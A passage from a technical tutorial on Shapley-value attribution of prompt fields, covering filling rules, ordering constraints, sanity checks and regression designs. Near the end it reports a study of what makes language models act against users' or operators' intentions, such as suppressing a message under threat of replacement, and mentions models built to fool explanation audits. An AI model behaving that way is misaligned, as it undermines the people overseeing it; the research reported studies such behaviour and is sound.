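If the analyst fills absent fields with values from other tickets, some of the resulting prompts make no sense. A report that nobody can log in may be paired with the lowest severity. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where a person who has never married can be given the relationship "husband". Kumar and colleagues describe a data set whose third column is the product of the first two. Filling in the third column independently will almost always give a value that is not that product.

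The model's output on such inputs may be a poor guide to how it handles real ones. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical image classifier that tends to answer "dog" whenever many random pixels are black. If black pixels stand in for absent ones, the explanation for a picture of a dog will partly reflect this tendency.

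Researchers have argued since 2019 about how to fill the gaps. Let $X'$ be a ticket drawn at random from past tickets. The two candidates for a coalition's score are

$$\mathbb E\big[f(x_C,X'_{N\setminus C})\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E\big[f(x_C,X'_{N\setminus C})\,\big|\,X'_C=x_C\big]$$

Independent filling takes the absent fields from any past ticket, while conditional filling takes them only from past tickets that match the fields still present. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditional filling but used independent filling as an approximation because it is much easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation.

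### The case for independent filling

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is itself the right definition. To adapt their main example to tickets, suppose half of the past tickets have severity 1 and went to queue A, and the other half have severity 4 and went to queue B. The model ignores the queue and gives a score of 2 for severity 1 and 0 for severity 4. The ticket to explain has severity 1 and queue A.

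| Fields present | Score, independent filling | Score, conditional filling |
|---|---:|---:|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| Severity | 2 | 2 |
| Queue | 1 | 2 |
| Severity, Queue | 2 | 2 |
| **Shapley value of Severity** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Shapley value of Queue** | 0 | 0.5 |

Under conditional filling, the queue gets half the credit even though changing it never changes the model's output. When only the queue is present, every matching past ticket has severity 1, so filling in the missing severity restores its value of 1. The null player property still holds for the game because the queue changes the coalition scores, but it fails for the model, which is what most readers care about.

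Janzing and colleagues argue that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, however the things they describe are related in the world. To measure the effect of one input, the analyst should therefore set that input and leave the distribution of the others unchanged. For example, typing "A" into the queue field doesn't make a ticket more severe, even if tickets in that queue usually are.

Setting some fields by hand breaks their link with the absent fields, but not the links among the absent fields. An analyst who replaces both Severity and the Summary should therefore copy both from the same past ticket. The replacement fields then agree with one another, and contradictions can arise only between them and the fields that were kept.

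### The case for conditional filling

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue instead that a model's behaviour on inputs it was never trained for is uncontrolled, so an average over such inputs can't reveal how the model works.

Frye and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known right answers. Each of 10,000 records had 20 numbers. In ordinary records, all 20 clustered around the same value, 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five clustered around the opposite value. An outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly, so they counted an explanation as wrong if those five numbers didn't receive the five largest Shapley values. With independent filling, a quarter of explanations were wrong when the data had little noise, and two thirds were wrong when it had the most. Conditional filling had a far lower error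 rate.

The detector's scores showed that mixing values from different records produced new outliers, so the detector flagged records that the calculation had created. The same check works for prompts. If the scores of the mixed prompts fall well outside the range of scores for real tickets, the Shapley values probably depend on combinations that don't matter in practice.

Frye and colleagues also see a benefit in crediting a field that the model doesn't use directly. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. With independent filling, the credit for sex fell to zero after retraining. With conditional filling, the explanations of the two models were similar, because other fields still revealed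 a person's sex. An auditor relying on independent filling could have concluded that the retrained model no longer treated men and women differently.

Someone could exploit this weakness on purpose. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanation looks fair.

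### Which rule suits prompts?

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between independent and conditional filling a catch-22. Independent filling relies on unrealistic inputs. Conditional filling requires modeling how every subset of fields predicts the rest, which means $2^d$ distributions for $d$ fields. It can also credit fields that the model being explained doesn't use, so the result depends on how many such fields the analyst includes as players.

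In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that the two rules answer different questions. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Body mass index received no credit under independent filling but some under conditional filling, because it is correlated with the fields the model did use.

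Chen and colleagues ran two further experiments, and a different rule did better in each. In the first, they explained a model of loan defaults, then set each applicant's most influential features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the ranking from independent filling. In the second, they simulated a drug response caused by 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional filling found more of the 40, because it also gave credit to genes that the model had left out when it used correlated ones instead.

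Each experiment favors the filling rule that matches its test. Independent filling measures how the model responds when one input changes, while finding causes that the model may have missed requires information from outside the model. This is largely Chen and colleagues' point. They recommend independent filling for most explanations of a model and conditional filling when the model is only a means of studying the world. Both remain in use. For example, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both for four prediction tasks based on US census data.

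Prompt attribution usually aims to explain how a model responds to text, so independent filling is the better default for replacing absent fields. Conditional filling is worth the effort when one field may be a proxy for another, for instance if a company has removed the customer's country but the Summary still reveals it. It is practical for a few fields that each have few possible values. No two free-text summaries match exactly, so the analyst would need a second language model to write plausible ones, and the credits would then depend on that model too.

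Deleting a field avoids much of the dispute. No replacement value appears in the prompt, so the language model may infer one from the remaining text. For a perfectly consistent predictor, with $s$ running over the possible severities and $x_C$ lacking the Severity line,

$$p(\mathrm{E}\mid x_C)=\sum_s p(s\mid x_C)\,p(\mathrm{E}\mid x_C,s)$$

This is conditional filling with the model's own implicit distribution over the severity. Real models may not satisfy the equation, and the absence of the line may also affect their output. But Janzing and colleagues' objection no longer applies, because every change in score is the model's response to a piece of text. If "Queue: A" gets credit under deletion, the model responded to it in at least one of the prompts.

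### Fields that need other fields

Suppose a prompt contains an error code and a rubric that explains the codes, and that neither field affects the log-odds alone but together they add 2. Each field's Shapley value is then 1. Half of that calculation uses a prompt with an unexplained code, which the company would never send.

The analyst can instead allow only joining orders in which the rubric comes before the code. The code then gets 2 and the rubric 0. These values still sum to the total, but they no longer satisfy symmetry. The rubric gets 0 because it adds nothing until the code is present, but deleting it would still reduce the total by the full 2.

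Li and colleagues apply such constraints to agent skills, which are full of internal references. A rule-based program, without a language model, divides the skill into units and records which units depend on which others. A unit with a link or file path depends on the file it points to, code that uses a name depends on the code that defines it, and the later rows of a table depend on the header. Li and colleagues score a coalition only if it includes every unit that its members depend on. They also add the units of a section consecutively where the dependencies allow it, similar to the grouping in the Owen value. They leave the remaining text unchanged, because repairing it would mix the effect of the repair with that of the deletion.

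On artificial skills with known structure, the method recovered the values of a redundant pair, a complementary pair, a harmful unit and a unit with no effect. Leave-one-out tests assigned no value to the redundant pair and counted the complementary pair's gain twice.

On four real skills, the values summed to between 0.95 and 1.04 times the measured gain in task success. This is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it looks, because estimates from sampled joining orders pass this efficiency check even when the values of individual units are badly wrong.

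#### How to weight the allowed orders

Once some orders are ruled out, the analyst must decide how to weight the rest. Li and colleagues build an order step by step, choosing at random among the units whose requirements are already present. They order whole blocks this way first, then the units inside each block. As a result, the allowed orders are not all equally likely. Li and colleagues include the order distribution in the definition of the value because a different distribution would give different numbers.

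In the hypothetical ticket example, suppose the support agent copied the severity from the form into the Summary, so the analyst requires Severity to join before the Summary. Three orders remain. The step-by-step method starts with Policy half the time, and then Severity and the Summary must follow in that order. Otherwise it starts with Severity, and the other two fields can follow in either order.

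| Calculation | Policy | Severity | Summary | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt without the Summary | 0.7 | 2.3 | | 3.0 |
| All six orders | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Three allowed orders, equally likely | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Three allowed orders, chosen step by step | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 3.2 |

With the step-by-step method, Policy and Severity keep the values they had without the Summary, and the Summary gets only what it adds to them. *Asymmetric Shapley values* proposes placing causes before their effects. Kumar and colleagues write that a fully redundant effect would then get zero and leave all other values unchanged. The zero is correct, but the other values stay the same only under suitable weights. If all allowed orders are equally likely, the other values can change, as Policy's does in the third row.

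Precedence also shifts credit in opposite directions for different kinds of dependence. The required field gets none of the joint gain in the code and rubric example, whereas Severity gets nearly all the shared credit in the ticket. The analyst should therefore be able to state a reason for each constraint, such as a broken reference or a known source of the information. Policy doesn't need a constraint in the ticket, because a rule about severity 1 is still readable when the severity is missing.

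### Values that exclude one another

Some players can never be present together. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* asked two open-weight models to complete "3+2=" after at most one of seven instructions and up to ten worked examples. The instructions included "To do addition, add the two numbers." and "To do addition, subtract the two numbers." If each instruction and each example is a player, no prompt can contain all 17 players, so there is no total for Shapley values to divide among them.

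Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner adjust the Shapley formula for this situation. Their version, as printed, is

$$\varphi_i=\frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{s}\left(\frac{(k_i-|s|)!\,|s|!}{k_i!}\right)^{-1}\big[v(s\cup\{i\})-v(s)\big]$$

where $k_i$ is the number of components that can appear alongside component $i$. An adjusted formula should reduce to the ordinary one when nothing is excluded, and this one doesn't. With $n$ compatible players, $k_i=n-1$, and the two sets of weights are

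$$\text{printed: }\frac{1}{n-1}\binom{n-1}{|s|}\qquad\qquad\text{Shapley: }\frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{|s|}^{-1}$$

The printed formula multiplies by the number of coalitions of each size when it should divide by it. In the hypothetical ticket example, it assigns 2.1 to Policy, 4.8 to Severity and 2.7 to the Summary, which sum to 9.6 instead of 3.2. Dropping the exponent −1 and replacing $1/k_i$ with $1/(k_i+1)$ restores the ordinary formula for compatible players.

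Even the corrected version doesn't suit the arithmetic experiment. Each worked example can appear with 16 other components, so its weights cover all the coalitions of those 16, including the many with two or more instructions. No prompt has more than one instruction, and the weights of the remaining coalitions sum to only 1/4. The weights for an instruction sum to 1, so an instruction that always added 1 to the score would get 1, while an example that did the same would get 0.25.

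Lauziere and colleagues probably used different weights in their code from the ones they printed. The printed weights would inflate the Shapley values of the examples more than eightyfold relative to those of the instructions. That is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.997 they report between Shapley values and regression coefficients for GPT-OSS-20B, since by far the two largest coefficients belong to instructions.

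A simpler solution is to run one ordinary attribution for each instruction, with that instruction and the ten examples as players. Each of the seven games has a complete prompt, a total and 2,048 coalitions. All seven share the 1,024 prompts without an instruction, so the analyst needs 8,192 scores, the same number that Lauziere and colleagues collected for each model. The analyst can average an example's value over the seven games to get a single figure, or compare its values between games to see whether it helps more with some instructions than with others. The analyst can also compare two instructions directly by treating the switch between them as a player.

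The same reasoning applies to any field with several possible values. "Severity: 1" and "Severity: 4" are two values of one player, and making them separate players would create tickets with both severities.

### Position in the text

All the Shapley values so far depend on the order of the fields in the text, which stays fixed while the joining order varies. A model that processes text from left to right has already processed Policy when it reaches Severity. If the fields were reversed, it would process Severity before Policy. Either layout could produce the stronger response, and averaging over joining orders can't determine which.

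To find out how much the layout matters, the analyst can repeat the whole attribution:

1. List the text orders that make sense. In the ticket, the answer instruction stays at the end and the three fields can appear in six orders.
2. For each text order, build every coalition with its fields in that order, score the prompts and calculate the Shapley values.
3. Report each field's mean value and its range across the text orders, along with the score of the complete prompt in each.

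Suppose that reversing the order of the three fields gave Policy 1.3, Severity 1.5 and Summary 0.8. The total would rise from 3.2 to 3.6, entirely because the complete prompt's score would rise from 2.0 to 2.4. The reference prompt has no fields to rearrange, so its score would stay the same. Policy's mean over the two layouts would be 1.0, which describes neither layout. An analyst explaining the company's actual prompt should therefore keep 0.7 as the main result for Policy and use 1.3 to show how much that result depends on the layout.

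Testing every coalition in every text order takes fewer prompts than multiplying the two counts suggests, because a small coalition produces the same prompt in many orders. Three fields need 16 different prompts instead of $6\times8=48$. Eight fields need 109,601, which is too many for most purposes. A smaller design uses as many text orders as there are fields, chosen so that each field appears once in every position. With eight fields, this takes at most 2,048 prompts. The position effect varies with the model and the prompt, so the result of one layout test shouldn't be assumed to hold for another.

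Deleting a field also shortens the prompt and moves all later text forward. Li and colleagues separate this effect from the loss of content by running the calculation twice, once with deletion and once with neutral placeholders of the same length. The value with placeholders measures the effect of the content, and the difference between the two values measures the effect of the space it takes up. They did this for one of their four skills, which answers questions about office documents. The differences were measurable but much smaller than the variation in the deletion values, so for that skill the content mattered more than the space. This comparison assumes that the model treats the placeholders as empty space, and Mohammadi's results with underscores are a reason to test that assumption first.

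## Checking the result and comparing it with simpler tests

A faulty program can produce Shapley values that look as plausible as correct ones. Running the five checks below in order saves time, because they start with faults in the program and end with limits of the values themselves.

### The sum and two planted fields

The Shapley values should sum to the score of the complete prompt minus the score of the reference prompt. If the analyst stored one score per coalition, a gap larger than rounding error means there is a bug, such as wrong weights or a missing coalition. The misprinted Shapley formula in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* fails this check. If the program draws new replies instead of storing scores, a gap is normal.

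Passing this check proves little. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that such a property is a theorem about the method, so it holds on every data set. TabSHAP's credits always sum to 1 because the last step of the calculation forces them to. The check is more useful if the analyst rescores the reference prompt and the complete prompt, because it then also catches an outdated score file or a change of model version.

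Next, the analyst adds a field that should make no difference, such as `Ticket ID: 48213`, and repeats the attribution with 16 coalitions instead of eight. The new field's Shapley value should be about zero. If it isn't, the analyst checks whether the stored scores change when the field is added to a coalition. If they do, the model is responding to the field's text and the calculation may well be right. If they don't, the program has a bug.

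Models respond to meaningless text. Lauziere and colleagues included a lone underscore among the instructions they placed before "3+2=". They scored each prompt by dividing the model's probability of answering "5" by its probability of doing so for the bare question. The underscore lowered this score by 0.231 on average for GPT-OSS-20B, or about five percentage points of probability, but by only 0.020 for Mistral-7B. An analyst can therefore add several irrelevant fields to a prompt and compare their values with those of the real fields. A real field whose value is no larger than theirs may have no effect beyond that of extra text.

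The third check adds a known effect. The simplest version changes only the stored scores. If the analyst adds 0.5 to the score of every coalition that contains Policy, Policy's value in the hypothetical ticket example must rise from 0.7 to 1.2, and the other two values must stay the same. If they don't, the arithmetic is wrong. Another version also tests the prompts by adding a line such as "Supervisor's note: the answer is E." The analyst then knows only the direction of the effect. A value near zero suggests the line never reached the model, and a large negative value suggests the program has swapped the two answers.

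### A paraphrased template

In the fourth check, the analyst rewrites the template in three to five ways that keep its meaning, scores every coalition again, and compares the signs, order and sizes of the Shapley values.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes three "logic traps", one of which is to treat a failed check as a defect of the attribution method. It discusses an earlier study that searched for sentences with nearly the same meaning and the same predicted label but different attributions, and concluded that two popular methods were fragile. Ju and colleagues object that the model may have processed the new sentence differently, in which case a good attribution should change. The unchanged label is only weak evidence that the model processed both sentences the same way, since a model with two labels would repeat its answer half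 the time even if it reasoned at random.

Exact Shapley values can change only if the scores do, so a failure means that the result describes one wording of the template. The analyst can then report the average values and their range over the paraphrases.

### Predicting the scores of coalitions

The last check adds up the Shapley values of the fields in each coalition and compares the sum with the coalition's true gain. For the hypothetical ticket example:

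| Fields present | Sum of Shapley values | True gain | Error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy | 0.7 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| Severity | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Summary | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.7 |
| Policy, Severity | 2.3 | 3.0 | −0.7 |
| Policy, Summary | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Severity, Summary | 2.5 | 2.2 | +0.3 |
| All three | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |

Although the values are exact, six of the seven predictions are wrong because the fields interact. Summary's value of 0.9 includes half of its −1.4 interaction with Severity. When Summary is the only field present, it has no overlap with Severity, so the prediction is 0.7 too low. In this example, every error is half the sum of the interactions between the fields that are present and those that are absent. Three numbers, one per field, can reproduce all the gains only if the fields don't interact.

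If the earlier checks pass and this one fails, the analyst should report the interactions and not use the values to predict the effect of a shortened prompt. When replies are sampled, part of the misfit may be noise, which the analyst can detect by scoring a few coalitions again. For long prompts, about thirty random coalitions not used in the estimate are enough for a rough test. Each should contain about half the fields, because the predictions for the reference prompt and the complete prompt are correct by construction.

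### TabSHAP's deletion test

Published studies more often use a deletion test, which removes fields from most credit to least and tracks how quickly the model's confidence in its original answer falls. Chaudhary and colleagues ran one with a fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the two data sets they used for TabSHAP. Adult Income has 48,842 rows with 14 fields each, and Heart Disease has 1,025 rows with 13.

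After each deletion, Chaudhary and colleagues recomputed the probability of the class the model had originally predicted and averaged it over the test rows. They compared TabSHAP's order with a random order and one based on Shapley values from XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The XGBoost values were calculated with TreeSHAP, an algorithm for such models. They report that the average probability fell faster with TabSHAP's order than with either baseline. They show this as curves but give no figure for the size of the difference or its uncertainty.

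Both baselines are easy to beat, since a random order contains no information and XGBoost's order comes from a different model. A harder baseline would rank the fields by how much the same language model's output changes when each one is left out. This would need no further model calls, because TabSHAP already scores every prompt with one field missing.

The hypothetical ticket example shows how such a comparison could favour Shapley values. Deleting the fields in order of Shapley value (Severity, Summary, Policy) lowers the log-odds from 2.0 to 0.8, −0.8 and −1.2. Deleting them in order of left-out effect (Severity, Policy, Summary) lowers the log-odds from 2.0 to 0.8, 0.4 and −1.2. The second order is slower because it puts Summary last. Summary's left-out effect is only 0.2, but deleting it after Severity lowers the log-odds by 1.6.

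### Why the test is partly circular

TabSHAP's deletion test removes fields the same way the attribution did. The first prompt on the curve lacks only the top field, and the attribution already included a score for that prompt. If deleting a field disrupts the model's prediction merely because the prompt looks odd, the field gets more credit and the curve falls faster. The test can therefore show that the ranking summarises the effects of deletion well, but not that deletion was a good way to measure the fields' influence.

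Ju and colleagues point out that a deletion test is itself an attribution method. When the test deletes a single token, it measures the effect of leaving that token out. They showed the consequences on a BERT model that classifies film reviews, using three attribution methods. Leave-one-out deletes a word, Marg averages over likely substitutes for it, and HEDGE replaces the other words with padding. In the table, higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

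| Attribution method | Test deletes important words | Test replaces important words | Test pads unimportant words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method wins the test that most resembles it, so a researcher could make any of the three come out best.

These tests can also be unreliable when they create unfamiliar inputs. *AttributionLab* (2023) checked them in a designed setting where the researchers knew which inputs mattered. The tests agreed with this ground truth much less well when they replaced pixels with values the network had never been trained on. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists several attempts to fix this problem. One, called ROAR, retrains the model on the reduced inputs to separate a feature's importance from the effect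 of giving the model an unfamiliar input. A later method, ROAD, fills the gaps instead, because its developers found that the pattern of gaps could itself reveal the class. Retraining is a poor fit for prompt attribution because it produces a new model instead of explaining the one the analyst wanted to understand.

A test that compares attribution methods also needs to remove the same amount of text for each method. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined tests that keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. A method with higher average scores keeps more words and can do better for that reason alone. They rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. Deleting one field per step has a milder version of this problem, because deleting a long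 summary removes far more text than deleting a one-digit severity.

The analyst can reduce the circularity by testing with a different absence rule. If the attribution deleted fields, the test can replace their values with those from other tickets. Passing under both rules is better evidence than passing under one, but an attribution may fail under the second rule only because the two rules measure different effects.

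### Agreement with another model

Chaudhary and colleagues also compared TabSHAP's overall ranking of the Adult Income fields with XGBoost's and found a rank correlation of about 0.65. Both rankings put capital gain and marital status high. The language model gave more weight to occupation and education, while XGBoost gave more to weekly working hours. The researchers conclude that the language model uses much of the same information in a different way.

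This may be true, but the correlation can't establish it. Even if the language model reasoned exactly like XGBoost, an inaccurate attribution could also give 0.65. The figure is also imprecise because there are only 14 fields. If they were a random sample, its 95% interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. For comparison, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a study of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

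Even a correlation of 1 would not prove that the attribution was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the language model reached its output. XGBoost is a separate model trained on the same data, and a faithful attribution should differ from XGBoost's wherever the two models work differently. A faithful attribution can also differ from human judgement. Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model to answer reading-comprehension questions, then blanked out the questions. The model kept its original answer for 64.0% of the samples. An attribution that gave the question little credit would therefore often be right about this model, even though people would call the question essential.

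### Removing or adding one field at a time

Shapley values cost many model calls, and for some purposes a cheaper design is better.

| Design | Prompts for $n$ fields | What it estimates | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one field at a time | $n+1$ | Left-out effects | Deciding which line to delete |
| Add one field at a time | $n+1$ | Alone effects | Deciding what to add to a bare prompt |
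| Regression over planned combinations | At least $n+1$, usually many more | Average effects over the combinations tested | Many fields, many prompts, or yes/no outcomes |
| Shapley values | $2^n$, or a sample of joining orders | Shares of the total change | Dividing credit for one output |

Running both one-field tests takes $2n+2$ prompts, or 22 for ten fields instead of 1,024. If no more than two fields interact at once, the midpoints between the two effects equal the Shapley values, as in the ticket. The analyst can check this condition by adding up the midpoints. If they don't sum to the total, larger groups of fields interact, and the midpoints aren't all Shapley values. A correct sum supports the condition but doesn't prove it, because several of these larger interactions could cancel out.

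*Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models* (Tang, Pitis and McIlraith, 2026) uses both tests to edit prompts. For each situation, they write two fixed replies, one that follows the safety policy and one that violates it. The output score, which they call the safety margin, is the average log-probability per token of the first reply minus that of the second. Their procedure deletes any sentence whose removal raises the margin by more than 0.2, and adds any proposed sentence that raises the margin of a minimal prompt by more than 0.15. It then scores the edited prompt and keeps the edits only if the margin has risen by at least 0.1.

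Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in five situations, including requests for private data and instructions hidden in a query. In the privacy case, a sentence expressing urgency lowered the margin most, and a rule protecting personal information raised it most. One sentence about conflicting instructions was mildly protective in the full prompt but harmful when tested alone. They rightly read such disagreements as a sign that parts of the prompt interact.

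The average margin rose in all five situations, each tested on five new queries, but it couldn't have fallen, because the procedure restores the original prompt whenever the edits don't help. The procedure also ran separately on each query, so the test doesn't show whether edits found for one query work for another. The reported gain of 14.41 in the privacy case is hard to believe as a per-token average, because it would multiply the average odds per token by about 1.8 million. It may be a total over the whole reply. The idea that a larger margin leads to safer replies is a hypothesis, as the paper acknowledges.

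Even so, the design suits the task. Someone repairing a prompt needs to know what a particular edit will do, whereas a Shapley value averages over many prompts that nobody intends to use. The final scoring step is essential because when two sentences are redundant with each other, one-field tests can make both look safe to delete, even though the prompt needs one of them.

### Regression over planned combinations

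A regression without interaction terms estimates an intercept and one coefficient per field. If every combination of fields appears equally often in the design, each coefficient is the field's Banzhaf value. In the hypothetical ticket example, the coefficients also equal the Shapley values, and the regression explains 87% of the variance in the eight scores. Its intercept is −1.0, while the reference prompt scores −1.2.

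The same discrepancy was much larger in the arithmetic study by Lauziere and colleagues. Their regressions without interactions explained 72% of the variance for Mistral-7B and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B. They interpret the intercepts, 1.604 and 3.324, as estimates of the score for the bare question. But the score is a ratio to the bare question's own probability, so the bare question's true score is 1 by definition, and the GPT-OSS-20B estimate is more than three times that. A regression can explain most of the variance and still be badly wrong about an important coalition, so those coalitions need to be checked directly.

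Lauziere and colleagues scored each prompt once, without random draws, so the unexplained variance comes from interactions, not noise. Allowing the worked examples to interact in groups of up to four raised the explained share to 85% and 80%. Pairs of wrong examples tended to do less damage together than the sum of their separate effects. The coefficients and Shapley values correlate highly (at least 0.969 for both models), mostly because they average the same scores in different ways, though the researchers take the correlations as validation.

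They also scored every possible prompt, so the regression didn't reduce the number of tests. Regression has an advantage when the analyst can test only a fraction of the combinations, as in a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) asked which features of a situation make language models act against their users' or operators' intentions, for example by suppressing a message. They varied 12 factors in 11 simulated workplaces and tested 23 models. Six factors were strategic, such as a threat to replace the AI or a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it, and six were not, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text.

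Combining every value of every factor would give about 7.4 million versions of one workplace. Järviniemi and colleagues drew each factor's value independently at random and collected 628,653 samples, about 2,500 on average for each pairing of a model with a workplace. Another language model judged whether each sample showed the unwanted behaviour. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changed the log-odds of that behaviour. Instructions to pursue a goal, goal conflicts, instructions against misaligned behaviour and instructions about acting independently had the largest effects.

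To compare the two groups of factors, they fitted the regression with the strategic factors, with the others, with all twelve and with none. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be the improvements in log-likelihood over the last of these from the strategic factors, the others and all twelve. The share they assign to the strategic factors is

$$\frac{A-B+C}{2C}=\frac{1}{C}\cdot\frac{A+(C-B)}{2}$$

This is a Shapley value with two players, divided by the total. $A$ is what the strategic group adds when it joins first, and $C-B$ is what it adds when it joins last. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the strategic group's share was between 30% and 70%. Regression and Shapley values can thus be combined, with regression making a large design practical and the Shapley formula dividing what the groups jointly explain.

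### Combining results over many prompts

A field can matter on every ticket and still have an average Shapley value of zero. Suppose the Severity field adds 1.6 to the log-odds of escalation on urgent tickets and subtracts 1.6 on trivial ones. With equal numbers of both, the mean is 0. It is best to report the two kinds of ticket separately, because the field's content explains the sign. If there is no obvious way to divide the prompts, the analyst can report the mean, the mean absolute value and the percentage of prompts with a positive value.

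In the AISI study, for example, more irrelevant text made the unwanted behaviour more common in Anthropic's models and less common in Meta's. It had almost no effect on Google's models and mixed effects on OpenAI's. Averaged over all 23 models, irrelevant text would seem hardly to matter. Järviniemi and colleagues avoided this problem by also fitting 253 separate regressions, one for each model in each workplace, and counting the signs of the clear effects. For goal instructions and goal conflicts, 92% of the clear effects had the expected sign.

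They also measured a factor's importance by adding up the absolute values of its coefficients, so that positive and negative ones don't cancel. As they note, this favours factors with many values, so a date with eight options can outrank a yes/no factor with a stronger effect. Mean absolute values have a similar bias when estimates are noisy. If a field has no effect and its estimate has a standard error of 0.3, the expected absolute value of the estimate is 0.24. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the average squared estimate removes the bias, and the square root of the result gives the typical size of an effect.

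The spread of a field's values across prompts has two sources, real differences between the prompts and error in each estimate. Let $\hat\phi_r$ be the estimate for prompt $r$, $\mathrm{se}_r$ its standard error and $s^2$ the variance of the estimates over $R$ prompts. The variance of the true values is then approximately

$$\hat\tau^2=s^2-\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathrm{se}_r^2$$

Suppose that a field's estimates over 50 tickets have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that each estimate has a standard error of 0.3. The true values then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25-0.09}=0.4$, and the mean has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{50}=0.07$. The result should include 0.4 as the variation in the field's influence between tickets, 0.3 as the standard error of each ticket's estimate, and 0.07 as the standard error of the mean. Doubling the joining orders per ticket would reduce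 the standard error of the mean to 0.064, while doubling the number of tickets would reduce it to 0.05.

If the analyst calculated exact values from exact log-odds, there is no sampling error, and the whole spread reflects real differences between tickets. The spread still excludes variation due to the template, because all the tickets use the same one, so the analyst has to estimate that variation from the paraphrases.

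A pooled regression can hide variation between prompts. When Järviniemi and colleagues combined models and workplaces, they gave each model-workplace pair its own base rate but assumed that each factor had the same effect in every pair. The interval around such an effect shows how precisely the data determine that shared value, and it can be narrow even if the effect has opposite signs in different models.

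The choice of prompts can also bias the average. Järviniemi and colleagues at first saw almost none of the behaviour they wanted to study, so they adjusted their workplaces to provoke it. Any change to a carefully tuned prompt is likely to weaken the result. If they had tuned one version with a threat until the model misbehaved, removing the threat would probably have reduced the misbehaviour even if threats had no general effect. They therefore tested their adjustments on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. Picking the support tickets with the most surprising answers creates the same risk, which an analyst can avoid by drawing tickets at random before looking at any output.
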